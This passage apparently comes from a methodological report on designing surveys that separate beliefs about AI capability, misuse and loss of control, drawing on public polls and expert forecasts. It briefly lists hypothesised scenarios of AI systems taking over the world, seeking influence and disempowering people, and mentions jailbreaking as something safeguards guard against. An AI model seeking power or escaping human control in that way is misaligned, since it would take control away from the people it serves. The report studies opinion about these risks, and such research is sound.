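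The researchers chose from a fixed list of possible harms taken from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public. Both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Next, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose reduced social interaction. Yet only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The groups seem to differ mainly over the benefits, since 36% of the public and under 1% of the researchers saw no way for AI to improve people's lives. Someone who saw only the 9% and 28% might conclude that the two groups feared quite different things. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but those based in the UK answered much like the rest.

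The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 51 categories into which O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers, these bear most directly on misuse and control:

| Category | Share of answers | Their description, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
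| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few dominant actors controlling AI |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |

The table uses "misuse" in a different sense from a misuse belief. The category's description would cover a manager who relies on a chatbot for a task it does badly. But its sample answer describes a powerful tool that people can misuse "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. The share of researchers who named deliberate harm in these first two categories could be anywhere from about 11% to 20%, depending on how many such answers the misuse category contains.

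Malicious use is one way of reaching an outcome such as existential risk, so an answer about terrorists wiping out humanity could go under either category, or both, since coders could assign each answer up to three. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation itself warns that the widely quoted 3% for existential risk is incomplete, because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

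The answers contain details that a fixed list would lose. One researcher worried about how "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would use AI much less intelligent than a superintelligence, and was not worried at all about a superintelligence going rogue. In one answer, the researcher named three kinds of actor, gave a rough level of capability and rejected a fear about control. On a list, the same person would have ticked "malicious use", as would people thinking of hackers. Others worried most about hype (5.1%) or progress slowing down (1.0%), which few survey designers would include on a list of harms.

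Open-ended questions can also separate these beliefs in public polls. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. When asked to explain why in their own words, those who thought it unsafe mainly mentioned inaccurate information, malicious use by bad actors, and too little control and regulation.

The 89% of researchers whose answers did not mention malicious use may still think it likely. In ESPAI, 73% of respondents rated dangerous groups with powerful tools a substantial or extreme concern. Capability beliefs also affect which worry comes to mind. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment more often than those who did not (5% compared with 1%) and hype less often (2% compared with 10%).

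### Polls that asked about both misuse and loss of control

In several national polls, including a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, pollsters asked the same people about both worries, which removes any difference between samples. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* gives the Reuters/Ipsos result on misuse by foreign rivals, and Futurism paraphrases the result on control. The table compares this poll with the American and Australian polls described above. Quotation marks show the pollster's own wording.

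| Poll | Dates and sample | Misuse | Loss of control | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 13–18 August 2025, 4,446 US adults | "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals": 77% | AI having consequences beyond our control: 67% | People worried about it |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | "Military surveillance and automated weapons": 61% | "Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways": 64% | People who call it a good reason not to develop expert-level AI |
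| Safe AI Campaign, fixed list | 20–28 January 2026, 2,010 Australian adults | "Criminal misuse and cyber-crime": 84% | "The risk of AI becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it": 68% | People very or moderately concerned |
| Safe AI Campaign, open question | Same people | Criminal and cyber misuse: 11% | Loss of control or misaligned AI: 10% | People who name it as the biggest risk |

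On the Australian fixed list, misuse led loss of control by 16 points. Part of that gap probably comes from the word "conscious" in the control item. A respondent who is sure that machines will never be conscious but expects people to lose control of them has no good answer to that item. In the open question, which assumed nothing about consciousness, the two worries were almost level. Five months earlier, in August 2025, loss of control had been slightly ahead, at 12% to 10%.

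The open question doesn't compare misuse and loss of control fairly either, because answers about misuse are spread over several categories, while nearly all answers about loss of control are in one. Another 15% of respondents named misinformation, deepfakes and manipulation, and 15% named privacy breaches and surveillance. Much of this harm is deliberate.

Different beliefs about capability may explain some of the rest. People can worry about cybercrime or foreign interference while thinking only of the AI they know, but a runaway system would have to be more advanced, and some respondents doubt that such AI will come. Bryson Gillette's poll described "Expert-level AI" that can pursue complex goals by itself and match skilled professionals before it asked about both kinds of risk. Loss of control then came out three points ahead of misuse. The polls differ in too many other ways to prove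 that the description explains the different result.

Bryson Gillette's poll asked whether various risks were good reasons not to build expert-level or "Superhuman" AI. The six risks of expert-level AI, including mass unemployment, all scored between 59% and 64%. The six for "Superhuman AI" scored between 61% and 66%, with 66% for AI "becoming impossible to control" and 65% for power concentrating in whoever creates it. Because such different dangers scored nearly the same, many respondents may have been expressing one overall opinion of AI instead of judging each risk separately. The question also mixes beliefs about risks with beliefs about benefits, since someone who thought loss of control was likely but the benefits were greater could have called it a bad reason.

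For a clean comparison, the two questions should differ only in the cause:

> Suppose companies have built AI systems that can do any office job as well as a skilled professional. How likely is each of these within the ten years after that?
>
> (a) Somebody deliberately uses such a system to kill at least 1,000 people.
>
> (b) Such a system causes at least 1,000 deaths that nobody intended, because the people running it cannot stop it.

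### How much AI adds and how much safeguards remove

Forecasters have given separate answers about added ability and defences in the case of biological weapons. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again on various assumptions. These are the experts' medians:

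| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the two kinds of safeguard, AI companies would keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the law would require suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. By the median estimates, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). These estimates assume that everyone adopts the safeguards. An expert who gave 0.4% on that assumption might still expect governments to pass no such law, so the questionnaire also needs a question about how likely adoption is.

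*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%, five times their starting figure.

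Later forecasts did not rise to that level. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which the Institute began planning in August 2025. Their median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. These were different people from the earlier forecasters, so nobody had necessarily changed their mind. But forecasters may also take a test result less seriously once AI has achieved it than they had predicted they would.

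This second survey asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial of how much AI helps with laboratory work. The non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had overestimated both rates, expecting 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with AI.

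Learning the result changed the respondents' views of the danger surprisingly little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%. It makes sense that the forecast rose less than the fivefold difference in success if most novices don't want to start an epidemic and others would be caught.

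How much AI adds also depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could help people with limited training perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done at a computer. Someone who has read that study and someone who has read about the trial could give opposite answers to "Does AI help amateurs make biological weapons?" and both be right about the evidence they know. The question should name the task and the generation of AI models, particularly since the models in the trial are now well over a year old.

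None of these percentages measures only misuse. Parry and colleagues note that "human-caused" includes accidental releases, such as a laboratory leak. A respondent who worries about careless scientists and one who worries about terrorists could both have answered 0.3%.

### Which cause would lie behind a disaster

Another way to measure beliefs about misuse is to assume that a disaster has happened and ask what caused it. LEAP's ranking of causes for a major AI harm event is a rough version of this. Deliberate weaponisation ranked below infrastructure errors, cyberattacks and military systems. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when such an event would happen, assuming it happened by 2050. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would happen by 2035.

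The ranking records how often forecasters named a cause, so it doesn't show how much of the 62% chance that experts gave such an event is due to misuse. The definition of the event also makes it easier for some causes to qualify. A cyberattack that kills nobody counts if it does $100 billion of damage, and a transport accident counts if it kills 50 people.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked for probabilities instead. In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents were to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's future or permanently ruins it, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had occurred:

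- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Many AI systems turn out to seek influence, and people lose theirs for good.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
- Somebody intentionally misuses AI, other than in such a war.
- Something else happens.

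The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "something else" it was 20%. By the median, the misuse scenario made up little more than a tenth of the danger, but the war scenario also covers some misuse. Its description gives the immediate cause as people's deliberate actions, such as using AI-enabled or nuclear weapons. Some of that is misuse by the definition in this report's first table, and some is war with older weapons. The mean for each scenario was 15% to 18%, so adding the whole war scenario to the misuse scenario would raise misuse to about a third of the danger. The median respondent's total for the first three scenarios, which are all failures of control, was 50%.

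Individual researchers disagreed far more than these similar averages suggest, so a government that planned around the average would be relying on a view that few of them hold. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each.

Asking respondents to assume that the catastrophe happens keeps their beliefs about its overall probability out of their answers. Someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can agree that misuse accounts for a fifth of it. The answers are therefore shares of the total risk, and respondents who give different shares can still see the same risk from misuse. If one respondent thinks a catastrophe has a 2% chance and attributes half of that to misuse, and another thinks it has a 20% chance and attributes a twentieth, both put the probability of catastrophic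 misuse at 1%.

The definition of the catastrophe caused more trouble, because it covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that involves no AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented it. The survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have told respondents so. Another reader objected that the definition combined the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, which call for opposite policies. A survey designer who borrows this format should define the catastrophe as one that AI helped to bring about, and should state whether a war counts as misuse before asking respondents to divide up the blame.

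## Testing whether the wording changes the answers

In the Safe AI Campaign's poll, concern about misuse was 16 points higher than concern about loss of control, probably in part because the item about control used the word "conscious". We can't tell from the poll, because every respondent saw the same item, but we could from a wording experiment. The pollster would randomly show half the respondents the original item and the other half "the risk of AI surpassing our ability to control it". If the second group were more concerned, by more than chance would explain, the cause was dropping the mention of consciousness.

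Without random assignment, something other than the wording could explain a difference in answers. If the pollster used the old item in January and the new one in June, five months of news could account for any change. The two versions should also differ in only one respect. A pollster who removed "conscious" and also replaced "risk" with "possibility" would not know which change mattered. Testing both changes takes four versions: the original, one with each change alone, and one with both.

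A single survey can include many such tests. In ESPAI, AI Impacts assigns question versions separately at each stage, so the version someone gets of one question is unrelated to the version they get of the next. Only the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities stays the same for each person, to avoid confusion.

Researchers should write down their predictions before they see the answers. At the usual 5% threshold, a survey with twenty comparisons will on average produce one "significant" difference even if the wording has no effect, and researchers can easily invent a reason for it afterwards. They should specify in advance which answer will change, in which direction and by how much. In a survey of the three beliefs, they should also specify which answers will stay the same.

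Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the fault in LEAP's question about panellists' votes, suggested in a comment on titotal's blog post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that most AI experts would call the slow scenario unlikely if they saw it by itself. This claim could serve as such a prediction. To test it, the Forecasting Research Institute could show half of a new sample only the slow scenario and the other half all three, then ask everyone how likely AI is to reach at least the slow level by the end of 2030. If Bouchard is right, the first group will give lower probabilities. Such an effect would distort answers about capability but not about controllability or misuse.

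### How many people each version needs

Suppose a researcher expects 50% of people to agree with one version of a question and 55% with another. The number of people needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two expected shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here that comes to

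7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

or about 3,120 people for the two versions. A difference of ten points would need only about 380 people per version, but one of two and a half points would need about 6,300. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. Many national polls interview 1,000 to 2,000 people in total, so they can detect large wording effects but will miss most small ones.

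Testing whether a wording change affects one belief *more than another* can require a much bigger sample. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a new phrase raises worry about control by five points more than it raises worry about misuse. If different people answer the two questions, the experiment needs four groups of about 3,100 people each. If the same people answer both, the researcher can compare each person's two answers directly, and about 1,560 people per version are again enough, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the answers. However, the first question may then influence the answer to the second.

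### Percentages and "1 in X" odds

The largest wording effect in this field comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of several disasters as a percentage. It later asked the same group to answer in the form "1 in X" and gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

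| Median answer | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. The 5% in this table is not the same measure as ESPAI's 5%, which came from AI researchers, concerned only AI and included disempowerment.

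The survey was not strictly a wording experiment. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, explains in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that the same people answered both times, so there were no random groups to compare. At least three things differed the second time: the answer format, the examples, and whether people had answered before. Someone who gets the same question twice may take it as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

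Randomly assigning respondents to four groups would separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. Two groups would see no examples, with one answering in percentages and the other in odds. The other two would use the same formats after seeing examples. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a smaller test with two groups. One would see examples of rare events but answer in percentages, and the other would see fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), and answer in odds. Very low answers in the first group would suggest that the examples were responsible, while very low answers in the second would suggest that the format was.

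Some later evidence suggests that the examples affected the answers. Karger says the Institute repeated the exercise without the rarest events, and several people simply chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that the event was as unlikely as anything listed. Examples can also raise an answer. When Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed this to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's response, but she answered in odds both times, so the format can't explain the change.

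People who distrust the percentages argue that 5% feels very small because most percentages in daily life fall between 1 and 99. Karger recalls a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When asked whether she meant there was no chance of it, she said the chance was not zero, maybe 15%. If 15% can express optimism, a survey respondent could easily write 5% for something they consider almost impossible.

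Katja Grace has answered this criticism of ESPAI for AI Impacts. She argues that a respondent who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That answers the charge of rounding well, but it doesn't address people like Khan, who may never have had a smaller number in mind and just picked one that sounded low. Grace's stronger point is that many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that all these answers also stand for minuscule risks. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or slightly higher figures, although more thought should have exposed them to other rare events. This supports her case, but worried people also have more reason to think about the subject.

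Experts can give very small probabilities. In LEAP's ninth round, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 if progress was slow. But LEAP's panellists, unlike most ESPAI respondents, get regular practice with probabilities. One of the Institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the odds format to affect experts and superforecasters less than the public. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. A thousandfold drop, far smaller than the public's, would turn the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction by AI into 0.003%.

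Karger said in 2024 that the Institute had not tried the odds version on experts. As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, and nobody appears to have published a replication since. Karger also described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about unlikely events. It can use events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, so researchers can check which format gives more accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do better, but Karger didn't know whether this would hold.

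Until someone runs that test on AI questions, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is safe to use as the public's estimate of the probability of extinction. The answer format affected the comparison between risks much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds.

The format could still distort a comparison of the three beliefs, because it probably matters most when probabilities are low. Someone who gives HLMI an even chance by 2047 will write "1 in 2", and reading a fact about lightning is unlikely to change that to 1 in a million. The same person's figure for an AI-assisted massacre might fall a thousandfold. Switching every question from percentages to odds would then make misuse look much less likely relative to capability, although nobody had changed their mind.

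Instructions can help, but common ones focus on the middle of the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explained to respondents what 0%, 50% and 100% mean and what answers above or below 50% mean. Those explanations don't help respondents choose between 1% and 0.001%. A designer who expects small answers should allow decimals and give examples of both common and rare events, then test whether different examples change the results.

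### Polls on pausing AI development

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about such a pause on 3 April, and critics objected that the question mentioned only the letter's supporters. YouGov then ran an experiment comparing three versions of the question. Later in April, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 US adults a question meant to be more neutral.

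| Poll | What respondents read first | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause because of "profound risks" | 69% |
| YouGov, experiment | Nothing | 58% |
| YouGov, experiment | The case for a pause | 61% |
| YouGov, experiment | The case for a pause and an opposing view | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders want a pause and others disagree | 51% |

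In the experiment, the context changed support by at most three points. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 4,200 people per version. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of mentioning the letter's supporters, but not against a small one.

It is tempting to attribute the lower figure of 51% to the neutral wording, as Rethink Priorities tentatively does. But YouGov's third version also gave both sides, and it still found 60% support. The two polls differed in several other ways:

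- Rethink Priorities wrote "some" technology leaders, while one of YouGov's versions gave their number as more than 1,000.
- The opposing view in the Rethink Priorities question came from "other technology leaders".
- Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, and 20% chose it. In YouGov's first poll, people could only support, oppose or be unsure.
- Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific and used a statistical model to estimate the views of all US adults. YouGov polled its own sample.
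- The polls took place on different days, at a time when AI was constantly in the news.

The neutral answer may account for much of the gap, because mild supporters can choose it instead. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll and 74% in YouGov's two-sided version, so the gap is still seven points. Polls can differ by at least that much for other reasons. YouGov's figure fell from 69% to 61% within weeks with the same framing, a bigger change than its experiment found between any two framings.

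Newer polls with quite different questions have found support in the same range. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports 67% in favour, 16% against and 17% unsure. Its question was about AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" and a pause "until stronger regulations are in place". In the Bryson Gillette poll published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

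These details could affect the three beliefs unequally. Someone who doubts that AI will ever outperform people at most tasks may support Verasight's pause because they don't expect it to stop anything, so part of that 67% may reflect low expectations of AI. The condition for ending the pause also matters, because stronger regulations might satisfy someone who worries about criminals, while someone who worries about runaway systems may want proof that the systems are safe. YouGov's phrase "profound risks" is vague enough to cover both worries, and mentioning it probably affects them about equally.

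### An added example that changed nothing

Grace and colleagues added work on reducing bias in AI models to the list of examples in one version of ESPAI's question about the priority of AI safety research. The answers to the two versions did not differ significantly, although the addition could have mattered a good deal, since many researchers who have no interest in human extinction care about biased hiring software.

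The test would probably have missed a rise of three or four points. If about half of the 1,329 respondents saw each version, it had 80% power to detect a difference of about seven points from the 70% who wanted a higher priority for safety research. Still, the result is reassuring for anyone comparing the two versions, and it is a reason not to assume that every edit ruins comparisons with earlier years.

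If the extra example had raised support, the new supporters would have been thinking of unfair treatment, which is neither a loss of control nor deliberate harm. An analyst who used the question as a rough measure of worry about control would still have counted them as worried about control.

### Time limits and lists of causes

In spring 2023, the share of Americans who appeared to expect extinction from AI ranged from 4% to 44%. In YouGov's poll, which set no time limit, 44% said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause the end of the human race. Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years, and 9% within ten. When the same people had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

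The ten-year and fifty-year figures come from the same respondents, so a difference between samples can't explain the 13-point gap. A time limit mainly affects the capability belief, because a person may think AI will be dangerous once it is powerful but not expect it to be powerful within ten years. If a questionnaire asks about misuse "in the next ten years" but sets no time limit for loss of control, that difference in wording will make people seem more worried about control.

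The 4% comes from a question that allows only one answer, so someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war 21% has to choose nuclear war. People also answer differently when they have no list. According to Rethink Priorities (2024), the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100 in their own words, and about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. An open question favours dangers that come easily to mind, while a list may introduce dangers people had never considered. Because people are familiar with cybercrime but not with loss of control, adding a list may raise worry about control more than worry about misuse. An experiment could test this by showing the list to a random half of respondents.

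### Statements that people can agree with

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that 92% of people agreed in 2023 that AI needs careful management. Acquiescence may have raised that figure a little, but the statement was also very hard to reject, since hardly anyone wants careless management. The strength of agreement is more informative. In Europe, the share who "totally" agreed rose from 53% in 2017 to 68% in 2023.

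A researcher can estimate acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 60% of one group agree that "people will be able to switch off any AI system" and 52% of the other agree that "people will not be able to switch off every AI system". The two claims can't both be true, yet the shares add up to 112%. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, at least 12% would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given. If exactly 12% would have done so, only 48% really believe the first claim and 40% the second, so the first claim lacks majority support even though 60% agreed with it.

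Acquiescence can distort a comparison between questions when only some of them ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, but their opportunity-or-risk question named a position at each end of the scale. Acquiescence can raise answers to the regulation question but has no obvious way to raise answers to the other. If only a survey's control question uses the agree-disagree format, control will look like the bigger worry if the statement is alarming, or the smaller one if it is reassuring.

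Using the format for all three beliefs avoids this, but if agreement always means more worry, people who agree easily will score high on capability, control and misuse alike. The averages will still be fairly comparable, but the three beliefs will seem more closely linked than they are. Asking directly how likely something is, with the same answer options each time, avoids both problems.

### What respondents read just before

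An earlier question can affect a later answer by bringing something to mind or by making people want to appear consistent. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI was a risk or an opportunity, then about predictability, and then whether AI requires regulation. Someone who has just called AI a risk may feel awkward opposing regulation. Researchers could measure this effect by reversing the order for half the sample.

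ESPAI allows a similar test, because only half of its respondents rated everyday dangers before reading about extinction. Anyone with the individual answers could compare the two halves' extinction figures. The figures from those who rated everyday dangers first should be higher if those dangers made AI seem more threatening overall, and lower if a list of ordinary problems made extinction seem far-fetched.

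Question order will probably affect some of these beliefs more than others. Respondents who have just answered several questions about hackers and terrorists will probably think of misuse when asked about risk in general. Questions about what AI will be able to do by 2050 may lead people to imagine much stronger systems when asked about control. The kind of system people have in mind can matter a lot. In Hou and colleagues' experiment with human-like language, reading about film recommendations rather than chatbots changed answers about control far more than the style of language did.

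A researcher can present the three sets of questions in random order. About a third of respondents will answer each set first, and their answers to it can't depend on the other two sets. If these answers differ from those given to the same set later in the survey, the order matters and the researcher should rely on the first answers. This leaves a smaller sample for each set, so a comparison that needs 1,560 people who answered a set first needs about 4,700 respondents in all.

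### People who have no opinion

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, a rise of eight points instead of eleven. The other three points may come from people who were undecided a year earlier.

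These shares depend on which answers a survey offers, including whether it offers "don't know". Only 4% chose "don't know" in the Rethink Priorities poll on a pause, which also had a neutral option. In YouGov's first poll, which had no neutral option, 18% were unsure. Some of the people who chose the neutral option in the Rethink Priorities poll presumably had no opinion.

A "don't know" option can create a false difference between two beliefs if people use it more on one question than the other. Most people have heard of online fraud, but fewer have considered whether a company could shut down a machine that outperforms its staff at everything. Suppose 48% of respondents call misuse likely and 12% don't know, while 40% call loss of control likely and 27% don't know. Misuse seems to lead by eight points, but among those with an opinion the share is 55% for both. It is better to keep the option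 and publish the results both with and without the people who used it, because undecided people would otherwise guess or choose the middle of the scale, and more of them would do so on the control question. To find out what undecided people would say, a researcher can leave the option out for a random half of respondents.

### What "AI" means to respondents

Bullock and colleagues drew on a survey that used several terms, including "robots/AIs", "LLMs" and "chatbots". They see this variety as a strength because a result that holds across several terms doesn't depend on any one of them. That is reasonable for measuring an overall attitude, but varying the terms is risky when comparing beliefs. If the control question mentions robots and the misuse question mentions chatbots, a difference between the answers may reflect what people think of robots and chatbots.

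A survey's description of AI may have a large effect on the answers. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have made people imagine hostile machines with plans of their own. But Monmouth interviewed only 805 people, and Rethink Priorities let respondents choose from more grades of good and harm. 46% of Monmouth's respondents expected equal amounts of good and harm, compared with 19% of Rethink Priorities' respondents, so many people who leaned slightly towards "good" may have had no suitable answer in the Monmouth poll. Because respondents weren't randomly assigned to descriptions, the polls can't show how much of the 39-point difference comes from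 the description.

Monmouth's description of AI as thinking for itself would probably raise fear of losing control more than fear of criminals, since criminals can misuse a computer that doesn't think for itself. A researcher could check by giving a random half of respondents that description and the other half a plain one, such as "computer systems that do tasks people normally do", and then asking everyone about both dangers. If Monmouth's description raised only the fear of losing control, a survey that used it would overstate how much more people fear the machines than the people using them.

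## Asking about risk while holding capability fixed

The description of AI that people read before a question can distort their answers, as Monmouth's may have done. A survey designer can also use a description to make everyone judge the same level of capability. A conditional question does this by having respondents assume that a stated event or state of affairs holds. In the notation used for respondents A and B, the answer to a general risk question is P(C), and the answer to a conditional question is P(C | V). People who expect very capable AI in three years and those who expect it in a century can both answer the conditional question, and their different timelines should affect their answers much less.

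The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe a level of capability by what AI can do, and give a date.
2. Ask respondents to assume that AI has reached this level, even if they doubt that it will.
3. Ask how likely the outcome is within a stated period after that date.
4. Repeat the question for another level, with the same outcome and the same period.

For example:

> Suppose that on 1 January 2035 the best AI systems can do any office job as well as a skilled professional, but very little physical work. How likely is AI to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population in the ten years after that? Please answer even if you think AI will not reach this level by 2035.

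For the second level, the designer could replace the office jobs with the definition of HLMI. Suppose Elif answers 1% for office jobs and 8% for HLMI, while Frank answers 4% both times. News that HLMI is close should make Elif much more worried, but it gives Frank no reason to change his estimate. He may think AI that can do office work already gives a terrorist enough help, and that better systems would help defenders as much as attackers.

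Some respondents will be certain that AI can't reach the stated level. A probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined, and these people may write 0% in protest, which an analyst would read as confidence that such AI would be safe. It is better to offer "I can't imagine this situation" as a separate answer and report how many people choose it.

Asking the same person about both levels also encourages them to give different answers, since they may assume the researcher expects this. The researcher can check for this effect by randomising the order of the levels, as with the sets of questions on the three beliefs.

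### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth round used conditional questions for several dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to assume either slow progress by 2030, with AI as a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period had died by its end. The panel also forecast the losses from cybercrime that the FBI will report. These are the median experts' answers:

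| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total risk of catastrophe this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
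| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times higher for 2030. The experts also gave a catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 a 15% chance if progress is rapid, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points for other causes. These sums are rough because medians from different questions don't add up exactly, but they suggest that rapid progress raised the experts' estimates of the risk from AI and not from other causes.

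The respondents disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others saw dangers such as nuclear war as substantial in their own right. A respondent who holds the first view will report a higher AI risk than one who holds the second, even if both expect the same wars.

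These questions mainly isolate disagreement about what would happen at a given level of capability. If one expert answers 2% for the rapid scenario and another 30%, the difference can't come from how likely they think rapid progress is. But the scenarios only describe AI up to the end of 2030, and the forecasts run to 2100. In the rapid scenario, 9 of the 10 percentage points of risk fall after 2030, when panellists were free to imagine any further progress. Similarly, in the slow scenario, one expert may expect AI to remain an assistant for the rest of the century, while another expects HLMI in 2045 after a slow start. Their answers for 2100 will then differ because of their beliefs about capability, which the condition was meant to hold fixed.

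A designer can avoid most of this by asking about a short period after AI reaches the stated level, as in the example about office jobs. Adding that AI gets no better during that period would fix capability completely, but respondents would then wonder why it had stopped improving. If they assume a worldwide ban, they will also assume governments strict enough to prevent other dangers.

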